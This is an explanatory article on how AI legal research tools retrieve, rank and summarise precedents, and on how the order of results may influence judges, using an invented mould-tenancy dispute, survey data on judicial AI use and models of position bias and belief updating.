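# How the order in which AI tools present precedents can influence judges

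## What does an AI research tool decide before a judge reads a case?

An AI legal research tool takes a question in ordinary language, searches a database of court decisions and returns a ranked list of cases, a written answer that cites cases, or both. Judges and their law clerks have searched electronic databases for decades. Newer tools match on meaning as well as on words, rank the results with trained models, and often use a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) to write up the findings before anyone in the judge's chambers has opened a decision.

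In a legal system built on precedent, earlier decisions are part of the law that a judge applies. An AI research tool determines which of those decisions the judge sees and in what order, so it can influence the ruling even when nobody asks it how the case should come out. The evidence on order is less direct than the evidence on selection, because the main experiment on case retrieval changed which cases its readers saw, not their order, and most of what researchers know about order comes from studies of other material.

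### Which cases a judge has to follow

A precedent is a past decision that a judge either must follow (binding precedent) or may consider but need not follow (persuasive precedent). Which kind it is depends mostly on which court decided it. Vertical precedent comes from a higher court in the same system and binds the courts below. Horizontal precedent comes from an equal court or the same court, and its force varies. For example, a panel of a US federal court of appeals must normally follow that court's earlier published panel decisions, but a federal trial judge doesn't have to follow the decisions of other federal trial judges.

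Even in a binding case, later courts must follow only the holding, which is the rule the court needed to reach its result, and not remarks made along the way. A California trial court may also choose between two published Court of Appeal decisions that conflict, and a ranked list can influence that choice more than it could influence a case where a single clear authority governs.

A sentence from a binding judgment reads just like one from a persuasive judgment. A search program can distinguish them only if its makers have supplied data on each case's court, date and later history, and decided how much weight to give those data.

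### From the question to the screen

Suppose a trial judge asks an AI research tool whether a tenant who moved out because of mould still owes the rest of the rent. The steps below follow a common design, though products differ and some merge or skip steps. The cases and numbers are invented.

The tool may begin by using a language model to turn the question into search terms, which the judge may never see. Filters narrow the search to a place and a period. If the model adds "constructive eviction" (the doctrine that a landlord who lets a home become unusable has in effect evicted the tenant), cases on that doctrine rank higher and cases on the landlord's separate duty to keep a home habitable rank lower.

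The tool then matches the query to past judgments. Word matching scores a judgment by how often it contains the query's words, with rare words counting for more. It works well for a statute number or a term of art, but it can miss an old judgment that uses "damp" where the query uses "mould". To match by meaning, a model turns each passage into a long list of numbers, called a vector, so that passages on similar subjects have vectors pointing in similar directions. The tool also turns the query into a vector and finds the passages whose vectors are at the smallest angle to it. This search can find the damp case, but it can also rank highly a case that has similar facts but was decided on an unrelated point of law, or a passage in which the court was only reciting the losing side's argument.

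Many tools run both searches and then have to merge two lists. One common formula, reciprocal rank fusion, gives each case this score:

score = 1 / (c + rank by words) + 1 / (c + rank by meaning)

The designers pick the constant c, often 60. For example, a decision that another trial court gave last year has "mould" on every page and ranks 1st by words but 40th by meaning. A 1974 appeal court decision, which binds our judge, ranks 12th on both lists. With c = 60, the trial court's decision scores 1/61 + 1/100 = 0.0264 and the appeal court's scores 1/72 + 1/72 = 0.0278, so the binding case ranks higher. With c = 10 and the same law and question, the scores are 1/11 + 1/50 = 0.111 and 1/22 + 1/22 = 0.091, so the binding case ranks lower.

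The merged results form the candidate set, which is all the cases the tool has found for the query before it ranks them a final time and cuts the list. For example, the set might hold 200 cases from a database of a million. If 20 cases in the database bear on the question and only 15 of them are in the set, even a very good final ranking cannot recover the other five. The tool can find them only by searching again, as multi-step "deep research" products can.

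Next comes re-ranking, in which a slower and more exact model compares the query with each candidate and scores the pair. Designers may also include other signals, such as the level of the court, the date, the number of later citations, a warning that a higher court has overruled the case, and the results that earlier users clicked. All of these signals have side effects. Citation counts raise famous old cases and lower a binding decision from last month that nobody has had time to cite. A preference for recent cases lowers the 1974 decision. Clicks tend to favor cases that earlier lists placed high.

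Next, the tool shortens the list, because a screen or a language model's input has limited room. If it keeps eight cases, it drops the ninth even when that case scored only slightly lower than the eighth. A small change in the tool's internal ranking can therefore determine whether the judge sees a case at all. For the judge, this is still a difference in selection, so an experiment has to vary the order in which the judge sees the eight remaining cases separately.

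The last step is the summary. In retrieval-augmented generation, a language model answers from documents retrieved by a search. The model receives our eight cases and writes three paragraphs that cite perhaps four of them, one in the opening sentence and another after a "but see". It has then selected and ordered the cases a second time, and it can also misstate what a case held. Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* that tools with access to real case databases can reduce the risk of invented cases, but that errors in summarising a holding are harder to remove. In the Washington Post report *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings*, Wu cites a 2024 Stanford study in which the legal tools of LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two big legal publishers, made mistakes on 17% to 33% of queries. Both companies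 say that the tools have improved significantly since.

Judges told Wu that most legal AI tools link to the cases they cite so that readers can check them. These links help readers catch wrong summaries, but they don't help readers find a case that the tool dropped at an earlier step, because the tool gives no link to it.

Judges may then narrow the material further. The review *Man and machine* (2026) describes an experiment by Dhami and Ayton on bail decisions, in which a simple rule using only two factors best fit the decisions of 75.5% of the participants. The parallel is loose because these were factors within a single case, not cases in a list. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that a judge who receives eight precedents will weigh all eight.

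### Names for the possible effects

A selection effect is a change in a decision caused by which cases the reader sees, while an order effect is a change caused only by the sequence in which the same cases appear. To find an order effect, a researcher has to show readers the same cases in different orders.

Several psychological mechanisms could lie behind either one. Anchoring is the pull of a number seen earlier on a later numerical judgment: if the top case on the list awarded the tenant $40,000, the judge's own figure may drift towards it. Priming is the influence of earlier exposure on later judgment by making some ideas easier to bring to mind, as when a first case about a dishonest landlord makes dishonesty the thing to look for. Primacy means greater weight for what comes first, and recency means greater weight for what comes last. A contrast effect pushes a judgment away from the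 example seen before it, so that a bad flat looks tolerable after a dreadful one. (The opposite, a pull towards the earlier example, is assimilation.)

Some of these mechanisms can work through either selection or order. The $40,000 award can act as an anchor because the tool included that case or because the tool put it first. An experiment that includes the case in only one group's list can't separate these two effects.

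### Cases on a list and scores for a person

Courts also use software that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and public debate about "AI in court" often conflates these risk tools with research tools. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025), an article on courts in Brazil, China and the United States, divides judicial AI into predictive systems, which find patterns in past data, and generative systems, which write. (The article is not about the Pakistani trial of a tool with the same name.) Research tools can fit both categories, because a search model also learns from past data and the summary added to its results is generative. It is more useful to distinguish research tools from risk tools by what they give the judge, since a research tool provides past decisions that the judge can read, distinguish or reject, while a risk tool provides a score about the defendant.

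The best-known risk tool in the United States is COMPAS. CalMatters, a California news organisation, cites an analysis that found COMPAS more often labelled Black people as likely to reoffend than white people with a similar record. According to Ferrari and colleagues, Brazil now forbids its courts to use AI to predict reoffending from personality traits. Because a risk score is a number, we may learn something about anchoring from studies of how judges react to one, but these studies don't test how a list of precedents affects judges.

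### How far judges use research tools

The best figures for the United States come from a survey by Jaitley and colleagues at Northwestern University. In December 2025 they emailed it to 502 of the 1,738 active federal judges, chosen at random in proportion to the numbers of bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges, and 112 replied. Just over 60% of respondents had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their judicial work, while 38.4% had never used any. Daily or weekly users made up 22.4% of respondents.

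With 112 answers, the 60% figure has a margin of error of about nine points either way from chance alone. The 390 judges who didn't answer add more uncertainty, because the true share in the sample could be anywhere from about 14%, if none of them uses AI, to above 90%, if all of them do. Neither extreme is likely, but judges who are interested in AI, or who have no reason to hide their use of it, may have been more likely to answer. Only six appeals judges replied. Fifteen judges also contradicted themselves by ticking "I don't use AI in my work" when they had just reported using one of the listed tools, three of them weekly.

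Legal research was the most common use of AI. Of the 110 judges who answered that question, 30.0% used AI for it, and judges reported this use by others in their chambers at a higher rate, 39.8%. Far fewer said that they used AI to "inform decisions" (4.5%) or to "make decisions" (1.8%). Those figures may understate AI's influence on decisions, because a judge who asks a tool for precedents would naturally tick "legal research", even though precedents inform decisions. One respondent used AI only for broad, open-ended questions, "to help steer me towards appropriate authority or precedent". A judge in that position has the least prior knowledge to help them notice a missing case.

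When a court buys an AI research tool, it partly determines which precedents its judges will see, because databases differ in what they hold and how they rank it. The AI research functions of Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database, had the most users among the judges (38.4%), ahead of ChatGPT (28.6%). About 8% had used the AI tools of LexisNexis. Wu reports that both publishers have contracts to supply AI tools to the federal judiciary. In California, roughly a dozen of the 51 trial courts that answered CalMatters' records requests said they use AI tools from LexisNexis, Thomson Reuters or Microsoft.

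California courts are also testing a tool built only for judges. Learned Hand, a company founded in 2024, combines language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google into what it calls an AI clerk. The Los Angeles County Superior Court began a pilot in February 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings*, half a dozen civil judges got access to the software, which can summarise motions and draft tentative rulings that the judges must review and edit. The pilot costs a little over $300,000 into early 2027. In Riverside County, which has a $10,000 agreement, court attorneys mainly use the tool to draft research memos for judges. The company says its users also include the Michigan Supreme Court and trial courts in ten states.

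Samantha Jessner, one of the Los Angeles judges testing the tool, told Wu that she may ask it for the controlling authorities in California on a subject. That query is almost the same as the one in the mould example, and the answer depends on every step from the rewrite to the summary. It isn't clear whether such answers have affected a live dispute in Los Angeles. The court told CalMatters that it tests the tool on motions that judges have already decided, though the contract also allows its use in live cases.

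Local critics worry more about the AI's draft rulings than its research. A Los Angeles judge outside the pilot told the Los Angeles Times that once an AI tentative ruling exists, "psychologically that has become your reference point". This resembles anchoring, with a proposed outcome in place of a number. The influence would be strong if it occurs, but it would come from the recommendation, and a court could turn off the drafting and still have a tool that ranks cases.

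Few figures are newer than the Northwestern survey. *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026) reports that only 10% to 12% of 135 San Diego County judges responded to a survey, and that several judges who had tried AI stopped using it after it produced inaccurate information. In Brazil, where judges' use of AI has risen sharply, *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna* (Motta, 2026) cites a National Council of Justice figure that 5.5% of judges systematically disclose when they use it. Los Angeles judges don't have to disclose their use either. Anyone trying to measure the effect of these tools from published judgments will mostly be unable to tell which judgments involved them.

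Elsewhere, courts are mostly at the pilot stage. India is piloting a research assistant that a state agency built for judges (IANS, 2026, *AI Tool for Judges Undergoes Pilot Tests*). South Korea's court administration opened a trial system that answers a legal question with a summary drawn from similar precedents and statutes (하, 2026, *사법부, AI 도입 속도… ‘재판지원 시스템’ 시범 오픈*). The judiciary of England and Wales accepts AI that supports judicial decisions but rules out AI that replaces them (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, October 2026, *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*). A tool that only lists precedents easily meets that standard, regardless of how its ranking affects judges.

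### China, where the law sets a search order

American judges leave the order of results largely to the vendor. China's Supreme People's Court, the country's highest, has written part of it into rules, although precedents there do not in general bind. Its guidance of July 2020, which the Library of Congress' *China* (2020) summarises, makes a search for similar cases compulsory in certain situations, for example when the governing principle is unclear or when a court president demands a search. The judge works through four categories in turn:

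1. Guiding Cases, which the Supreme People's Court issues as models for lower courts
2. the same court's "typical" cases and its own judgments
3. reference cases and judgments from the provincial high court
4. judgments of the next higher court and of the judge's own court

Once a judge finds a similar case in one category, they no longer have to search the rest. Under the guidance, decisions from the last three years take priority, except among the Guiding Cases. In a retrieval pipeline, this would be a ranking by source and date with a very early cutoff. A judge "should refer to" a similar Guiding Case unless later law conflicts with it, and may consider similar cases from the other categories.

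A second rule, in force since May 2024, widened the duty. It governs the People's Court Case Database, a collection of edited cases that the Supreme People's Court has approved. Article 19, as translated by Wininger (2024) in *China's Supreme People's Court Releases Working Procedures*, requires courts at all levels to search the database when they hear a case and to decide with reference to similar cases in it. *人民法院案例库若干重要问题解读*, by 周, 司 and colleagues (2024) in the Supreme People's Court's research office, states the duty in the same terms in Chinese. Article 21 lets a judge draw on the reasoning of a database case but not use the case as the legal basis of the judgment. Article 22 makes use of the database part of how courts evaluate the quality of a judge's work, which gives judges some incentive to comply. The 2024 rule did not formally replace the 2020 search order. Finder's *Update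 on the People's Court Case Database*, written about ten months after the database opened, still treats an updated version of that order as something that might come.

Article 4 may matter most here, because it generally limits the database to two reference cases on any one legal issue. When Finder searched the database for "sexual harassment", she got three cases. With so few results, their order matters little, and nearly all the influence lies with the officials who chose and edited the cases. Judges whom Finder asked complained that there are too few cases in a given field to compare and that the summaries leave out too many facts. People at the court also filter the cases. Yuan Ye, a law student writing on Finder's blog, describes searching for similar cases as a court intern and giving the results to the judge's assistant, who reviewed them before the judge saw them. An AI tool that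 takes over this work replaces their filtering with its own, so a fair test would compare the two.

The order of results will matter more as the case database grows. It held 5,332 cases in February 2026, according to Cao (2026) in *Feedback helps top court upgrade case database*, up from the 4,338 that Finder counted. Cao also reports that a member of the national legislature has asked for AI filtering, search by meaning and personalised recommendations. With personalised results, two judges who entered the same query could see different cases. The Supreme People's Court is piloting an AI assistant in some intermediate and basic courts, and in November 2026 it consulted legislators, scholars and lawyers on draft rules for AI-assisted trials. In the court's own account of those meetings, *法官主导、技术辅助、提质增效* (2026), one participant praises the assistant for having the case database built in.

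## When is the influence of a ranked precedent a bias?

China's rules require judges to search for similar cases and take them into account, so a judge who changes a ruling after such a search is using it as intended. Common-law systems, such as those of England and the United States, go further. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* explains, a lower court there must follow a binding decision even if it thinks the decision was wrong. It can avoid doing so only by distinguishing the case, that is, by pointing to a factual difference that justifies a narrower rule.

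Suppose the judge in the mould dispute at first leans towards the landlord, then reads the binding 1974 appeal decision and rules for the tenant. The precedent changed the outcome, as precedents are supposed to. So evidence that a list of cases influenced a judge doesn't prove bias.

It would also be hard to define bias as more influence than precedents normally have, because it is uncertain how much they normally have. *Judicial Decision-Making* (Engel, 2022), a survey of experiments, cites one in which judges followed precedent only nominally although their legal system bound them to follow it, and another in which judges took precedent into account although procedural rules forbade it.

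### The invariance test

An easier approach is to look for influence from something that shouldn't matter. Hold the case, the law and the set of precedents fixed, change only the order of the list, and ask whether the decision changes. If D stands for the decision, it is invariant to order when

D(case, law, set, order 1) = D(case, law, set, order 2)

for any two orders. If the two sides differ, there is an order effect.

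Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, applied the same idea to evidence. They gave language models short criminal cases, with the incriminating evidence either before or after the exonerating evidence, and compared the models' ratings of guilt. The order changed the ratings given by OpenAI's GPT-4o and, to a lesser degree, GPT-5.2. The study varied the order of evidence within a case, not the order of precedents, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model's summary of a list of cases is unaffected by their order.

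A judge cannot decide the same dispute twice with a fresh mind, so researchers randomly divide judges into groups, show each group the precedents in a different order, and compare the groups' decisions. If only the order differs, any gap too large to be due to chance must come from the order.

*Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (2025) argues that the order of cases should not matter to a fully rational adjudicator, who applies the same values to the facts of every case. The article makes an exception for the duty to follow precedent, since a court that decides case A before case B may have to follow A when it decides B. This exception doesn't cover a list of search results, because courts have already decided every case on it, and moving a case up or down the list changes neither its date nor its holding.

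### Four lists

In the simplest example, the tool lists the binding 1974 decision first and the judge follows it. If the judge would still have found and followed it in sixth place, the ruling passes the test. If the judge would have overlooked it there and ruled for the landlord, the ruling fails, but it would be odd to fault the tool for listing the case first. The test can only detect that the order made a difference. We need the law of precedent to tell which order did the harm, and here it clearly favors putting the binding case where the judge will read it.

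Suppose instead that no binding case exists and the top two results come from other trial courts, one favoring the tenant and the other the landlord. Lawyers who read both without seeing the ranking rate them as equally relevant. If judges who see the case favoring the tenant first rule for the tenant more often than judges who see the other case first, neither legal authority nor relevance can explain the gap, which makes this the clearest bias of the four examples.

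Pan and colleagues made a similar swap with Google results in 2007. They gave three groups of students ten search tasks each, according to a later eye-tracking study, *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*. One group saw Google's original order, another saw the top two results swapped, and the third saw the whole page in reverse order. Pan and colleagues concluded that the students trusted Google's positioning more than their own evaluation of the results.

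A reordering can also push a relevant case onto the second page of results, where the judge never opens it. This counts as an order effect because the tool returns the same set of cases either way, but it works much like a selection effect because the judge doesn't read the case. An experimenter can separate the effect of position on which cases judges read from its effect on how much weight they give to cases they have read by recording which cases each judge opens. Making judges read all the results would remove the effect if position only changes what they read, but some of it would remain if position also changes the weight they give to those cases.

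There is some evidence that the position of a search result affects what people read more than what they believe. Williams-Ceci, Macy and Naaman (2024), in *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results*, showed 3,196 people search results about Covid-19 in randomised order. Participants clicked higher results more often but did not rate them as more trustworthy. However, they were members of the public rating health sources, which is a different task from a judge weighing precedents.

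Finally, suppose that all eight cases on the list are relevant and favor the tenant. The judge rules for the tenant and would do so whatever order the cases were in, so the decision passes the invariance test. The law may be that one-sided, or the tool may have left out equally relevant cases that favor landlords. Shuffling the eight cases cannot reveal such an omission.

### The objection that rank is information

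If a tool ranks cases by relevance, a busy judge reasonably starts at the top, and a judge who sees a different order has received different information. On this view, it may be rational for a decision to depend on the order.

McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, make a rigorous version of this argument about framing effects, in which equivalent descriptions lead to different choices. They point out that such an effect is irrational only if the descriptions carry the same relevant information, and often they don't. In an earlier experiment by two of them, people describing a research team to a manager were more likely to give its number of successes if the team was strong than if it was weak. A manager who hears "30 successes out of 50" therefore has some reason to think better of the team than one who hears "20 failures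 out of 50", even though the two records are identical.

The same argument applies to lists. Suppose that when two cases differ in relevance, the tool ranks the more relevant one higher 80% of the time. A judge who has read neither should then be 80% confident that the higher one is more relevant, and should read it first. If the tool is right only 50% of the time, its order is no better than chance.

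Rank is evidence of relevance only to the extent that the tool is accurate, and judges rarely know how accurate it is. In the earlier example of merging two searches, changing one constant reversed the order of two cases, although neither had become more relevant. The definition of relevance can also distort the ranking. Many researchers count a past case as relevant if a later judgment cited it. *Fenced Citation-Context Retrieval for Case Law* (2026) warns that a system built to recover citations can inherit the biases of citation practice, such as favoring famous cases or those from higher courts.

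Even an accurate ranking by relevance is not evidence of which side should win. If the top case favors the landlord, its rank is a reason to read it carefully. Once the judge has read it and the competing cases, they can assess the relevance of each directly, and should give the top case extra weight only if it deserves it on its merits. Similarly, McKenzie and colleagues argue that a framing effect is defensible only if whatever leads the speaker to choose a description also justifies the listener's response to it. Here, the tool ranks a case first because it is relevant, which justifies reading it early but not finding for the party that won it.

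The objection still has some force, because a judge who has no time to read past the third case, or who knows that the tool assesses relevance better than they do, has good reason to rely on rank. It is strongest when the tool is accurate and time is short, and it weakens as the judge reads more of the list.

When researchers assign the order of precedents at random, the order contains no information about relevance, but the judges may not know that. A judge who trusts the order may be reasoning sensibly from a false premise. An order effect in such an experiment therefore shows that the judges' rulings depend on the order, but not that the judges are irrational. A court choosing a tool needs to know about this effect even if every judge behaved reasonably.

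### Why the test needs no correct answer

Showing that a ranking leads judges to wrong outcomes would prove that it does harm, but this requires knowing the right outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes some disputes as legally indeterminate. In such disputes, the opposing arguments may be equally strong in law, or there may be no rational way to rank them, so a judge could reach more than one outcome without being wrong. Scholars disagree about how common these disputes are.

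Fischman (2014), in *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, distinguishes inconsistency (how often two judges would decide the same case differently), indeterminacy (how often the law requires no single result), and error (how often a decision conflicts with the result that the law requires). Researchers can put limits on inconsistency from the decisions alone, but to measure error they must also assume something about indeterminacy.

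His arithmetic for two judges works equally well for two orders of a list. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of cases that tenants win under each order, and d the share of cases in which the winner changes with the order. Then

|p₁ − p₂| ≤ d ≤ min(p₁ + p₂, 2 − p₁ − p₂)

If tenants win 60% of cases under one order and 48% under the other, the order changes the winner in between 12% and 92% of cases. The range is wide because we can't tell from the win rates whether the same tenants win both times. In Fischman's example from the US Supreme Court, Justice Thomas voted in the liberal direction 29% of the time and Justice Ginsburg 62%. With those rates, they could have disagreed in anywhere from 33% to 91% of cases, and they actually disagreed in 41%.

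The order can therefore have a large effect even when win rates are equal. If tenants win half their cases under both orders, d could be anywhere from zero to 100%, because the order may help some tenants and harm just as many others. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by recording whether the judge sided with the party that the top case favors, instead of whether the tenant won. Effects that would cancel out in the tenants' win rate then add up.

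If every dispute has exactly one right answer, the 12% also limits how accurate the decisions can be, because a case whose winner changes with the order must be wrongly decided under one of the two orders. The average error rate across the orders is at least 6%, half of the 12%. If the law permits either result in all those cases, the error rate could be zero. We can't tell from the decisions alone which is true, but the order effect is the same size either way.

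Researchers have already measured disagreement between judges in this way, without having to determine which cases deserved to win. *Judicial Errors*, a study of Canadian refugee appeals, finds that decision-makers would disagree in at least 17% of them, which is a lot when the average approval rate is 14%.

If either result is lawful, it may not be a mistake to let the order of the precedents settle the case. McKenzie and colleagues argue that people's values are often too imprecise to rank every pair of options, and that it is then no error to choose differently when the options are presented differently. To adapt their example, suppose a judge thinks similarity of facts matters somewhere between two and three times as much as quality of reasoning, but has no more exact weight in mind. The tenant's precedent scores 5 on facts and 5 on reasoning, while the landlord's scores 4 and 7.5. The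 landlord's precedent leads by 15.5 to 15 if facts count twice as much, and the tenant's leads by 20 to 19.5 if they count three times as much. The judge can therefore follow either without making a mistake.

This may excuse the judge, but it doesn't help a tenant who loses because the software listed the cases differently than it had for an earlier tenant with the same mould and the same lease. Courts owe people predictable rules and like treatment in like cases, and Fischman treats inconsistency as evidence about whether they provide them. He notes that some scholars don't regard unequal treatment as unjust in itself, only as a sign that one of the decisions was wrong. Courts already tolerate some arbitrariness of this kind, since the outcome can depend on which judge hears the case. But with a ranking, one vendor's setting can push many judges in the same direction.

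Judges may also rely on these tools most in close cases. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman hypothesize in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help* that judges may turn to language models more for difficult questions than for routine ones. If they are right, a test that used only easy cases would understate the effect of order.

### What the test misses

A decision can pass the invariance test and still be wrong. If every judge misreads the same statute, their decisions may stay the same when the precedents are reordered. Fischman imagines a court where two judges decide every case identically but wrongly. Adding a third judge who is always right would make the court more accurate but less consistent.

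The test's most important gap is that it can't detect a bias in how the tool chose the precedents, because it holds the set fixed. The main experiment on case retrieval varied the set, not the order.

Looking for a selection effect requires comparing the list with the relevant cases in the candidate set. In the earlier example, there were 15 relevant cases. If 14 of them favor tenants and one favors landlords, eight cases drawn at random from the 15 would all favor tenants 47% of the time, so a one-sided list would not be surprising. If the split is nine to six, the probability falls to 0.14%, or about one in 700, and a list of eight tenants' wins would need an explanation. A good explanation would be that higher courts have since overruled the cases landlords won, and a bad one would be that the tool adds "constructive eviction" to every query, which lowers the rank of those cases.

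Even a list whose outcomes clearly favor one side may not push the judge towards that side. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) varied the outcomes and facts of earlier cases separately, and found that they moved language models' decisions on a borderline case in opposite directions, with the facts having a contrast effect. If judges react the same way, which the experiment didn't test, eight wins by tenants in dreadful flats could make a damp flat look tolerable. To find out, researchers would have to vary which cases judges see and measure what they decide.

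The comparison also depends on how complete the candidate set is. If the five relevant cases that the tool's first search missed all favor landlords, a list that matches the candidate set perfectly will still be one-sided, and only a separate search of the database can reveal the missing cases.

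## How could the order of a list change what a judge considers?

Even if the tool shows every relevant case in the mould dispute, their order can affect which ones the judge opens, when the judge stops looking and how much weight each case gets relative to the others. Order may also affect which cases the judge cites, and a tool that counts citations will then rank those cases higher for the next judge.

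### Opening a case

Position bias is the tendency to open, read or prefer an item because of its place in a list. Search engineers often describe it with the position-based model, which researchers applied to data from the Chinese search engine Baidu in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (2024):

P(opened) = P(examined at rank k) × P(judged relevant)

The first factor is the exposure of rank k, the probability that a reader looks at the entry there. It depends only on the rank. The second is the probability that a reader who has looked at the entry thinks it worth opening, which depends on the query and the case but not on the rank.

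The exposure figures below are illustrative.

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Suppose 90% of judges who notice the binding 1974 decision would open it. If 70% notice it in second place and 20% notice it in sixth, then 63% of all judges open it in second place (0.70 × 0.90) and only 18% open it in sixth. Suppose also that 40% of judges who notice a weaker case would open it. If 90% notice that case in first place, 36% of all judges open it, twice as many as open the binding decision in sixth place.

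Suppose five of the ten cases favor the tenant and five favor the landlord. If the tenant's cases hold ranks 1 to 5, the judge examines 2.70 of them on average and only 0.60 of the landlord's. If the sides alternate, starting with the tenant, the judge examines an average of 1.88 of the tenant's cases and 1.42 of the landlord's. Alternating removes most of the gap, but the judge still examines about a third more cases from the side listed first.

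A judge may also miss one side completely. If the tenant's cases fill the top five places, a judge who decides independently whether to look at each entry has a 52% chance of examining none of the landlord's cases. For a judge who reads from the top and stops somewhere, the chance is 80%, because only 20% of judges reach rank 6. If the two sides' cases alternate, these chances fall to 13% and 30%.

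The first real measurements of which results people see came from eye-tracking. According to *Considerations for Eye Tracking Experiments in Information Retrieval* (2020), researchers first tracked the eyes of search engine users in 2003. Researchers later studied whether people judge each result before moving down the list or scan several before choosing. Eye-tracking also showed that people are more likely to see results near the top. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) builds on this finding by giving each rank its own probability that a user will examine the result there.

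*Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2017) cites data from February 2017 in which the first three results received 62.3% of clicks. Search engines try to put the best results first, so we can't tell from this figure how much position matters and how much quality does. Experiments that reorder the results, as Pan and colleagues did with Google results in 2007, can separate the two effects.

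There is less evidence on legal searches. In *An Intent Taxonomy of Legal Case Retrieval* (2023), 36 people qualified to practise law in China searched a commercial case database to answer set questions, such as whether a stabbing was an intentional killing or an intentional injury. Eight were lawyers and the rest were law students. The cases they opened had an average rank between 2.8 and 4.2, depending on the type of question. They opened about one in five of the results their mouse pointer passed over, a rough measure of the second factor in the model.

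Nobody randomised the order in that study, so the participants may have opened high-ranking cases because those cases were better. However, they could also name a result's rank as a reason for opening it, and rank mattered more to them when researching a legal question than when looking for a particular case.

Judging relevance also takes more reading for case law than for web pages. *Improving Legal Case Retrieval with Brain Signals* (2024) notes that judgments are long, so searchers may have to open every result and study it for some time. This might weaken position bias by making people open more cases, or strengthen it because opening the wrong case wastes more time. The intent taxonomy researchers lean towards the second view for open legal questions.

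The position-based model leaves out one plausible effect of rank, which is that people may open a high result they would otherwise have rejected because they trust the ranking. *Doubly-Robust Estimation for Correcting Position-Bias in Click Feedback* (2022) allows for this with a second term:

P(opened at rank k) = αₖ × P(judged relevant) + βₖ

Here βₖ is the probability that a reader opens a case at rank k that they wouldn't have chosen on its merits, and αₖ is how much a relevant case gains over an irrelevant one at that rank. If α₁ is 0.80 and β₁ is 0.10, readers open the weaker case in first place 42% of the time instead of 36%. Earlier tests by Agarwal and colleagues suggest that a model with this term is more accurate than one without it.

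### When the search stops

A judge looking for a case they already know can stop when it appears, but one who wants to know how courts treat mould must decide when they have read enough. In the second kind of search, the Chinese searchers viewed an average of 1.06 pages of results per query, so they rarely went past the first page.

They did enter nearly seven queries per task, though, and opened nearly six cases, which gives a low-ranking case more chances to be opened than a single list would. If each of seven queries independently gives the judge an 18% chance of opening the 1974 decision, the chance of opening it at least once is 1 − 0.82⁷, or about 75%. But if the tool puts the decision in sixth place every time and the judge never reads past the fifth, the judge won't open it however many queries they enter. Repeated searches could even shift the judge's opinion further, since *The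 “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* reports that opinions shift more when people repeatedly see content with a similar bias.

A written answer above the list may lead people to open fewer results. In an election experiment reported in *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, participants who saw an answer box above the search results clicked on 3.35 results on average, compared with 4.25 for those who saw no box. The box didn't significantly affect how long they searched or how far their votes shifted. An AI research tool's summary is longer than an answer box and cites its cases, so it might replace more reading, but we can't infer that from an experiment on elections.

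Users can also stop searching early because nothing on the list contradicts what they expected. Price (2025), in *Journal Article*, summarises Eugina Leung and Oleg Urminsky's analysis of 21 studies with 9,906 participants. The analysis links people's beliefs to their own biased searches and to how narrowly search engines and AI tools optimise results. Broader searches made people more likely to update their beliefs. This effect comes from which results are selected, so reordering them wouldn't fix it.

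### How the first case affects the next

The first case a judge reads can affect how the judge defines the issue. In a dispute over mould in a rented flat, if the first case is about constructive eviction, the judge may start by asking whether the mould made the flat unusable. If it is about the duty to keep a home habitable, the judge may ask whether the landlord made repairs in time. A later case about a landlord who ignored a leaking roof for a year would seem more relevant to the second question than to the first.

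Psychologists have several theories of how people combine material that arrives in sequence, and they disagree about whether the first or the last item should count for more. The best known is the belief-adjustment model, which Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published in 1992. Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues, in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*, describe it as a process in which people anchor on their current belief and then adjust it according to how strongly each new item confirms or contradicts it. In symbols,

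Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ + wₖ × [s(xₖ) − R]

Applied to the mould dispute, Sₖ is how strongly the judge believes, after reading k cases, that the tenant should win, on a scale from 0 to 1. The strength of case k, s(xₖ), runs from −1 (strongly for the landlord) to +1 (strongly for the tenant). R is a reference point, which is zero when the judge treats each case as counting for or against the tenant. The weight wₖ depends on the current belief:

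- for a case that favors the tenant, wₖ = β × (1 − Sₖ₋₁)
- for a case that favors the landlord, wₖ = α × Sₖ₋₁

The constants α and β measure how sensitive the judge is to each kind of case. In this example, both are 1, the judge's belief starts at 0.50, and the judge reads one case for each side, with strengths of +0.6 for the tenant's and −0.6 for the landlord's. If the tenant's case comes first, the belief rises to 0.80 and then falls to 0.32. If the landlord's comes first, it falls to 0.20 and then rises to 0.68. In both orders, the judge finally leans towards the side whose case came last, which is a recency effect.

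Recency arises here because a contrary case lowers a strong belief more than a weak one. The landlord's case lowers the belief by 0.48 when it starts at 0.80, but by only 0.30 when it starts at 0.50. If both cases favor the tenant, the order makes no difference. Strengths of 0.6 and 0.3 bring the belief to 0.86 either way. In *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993), participants showed recency when the evidence conflicted, and showed more of it when the conflicting items differed more in strength. The effect persisted after training meant to help them understand the task.

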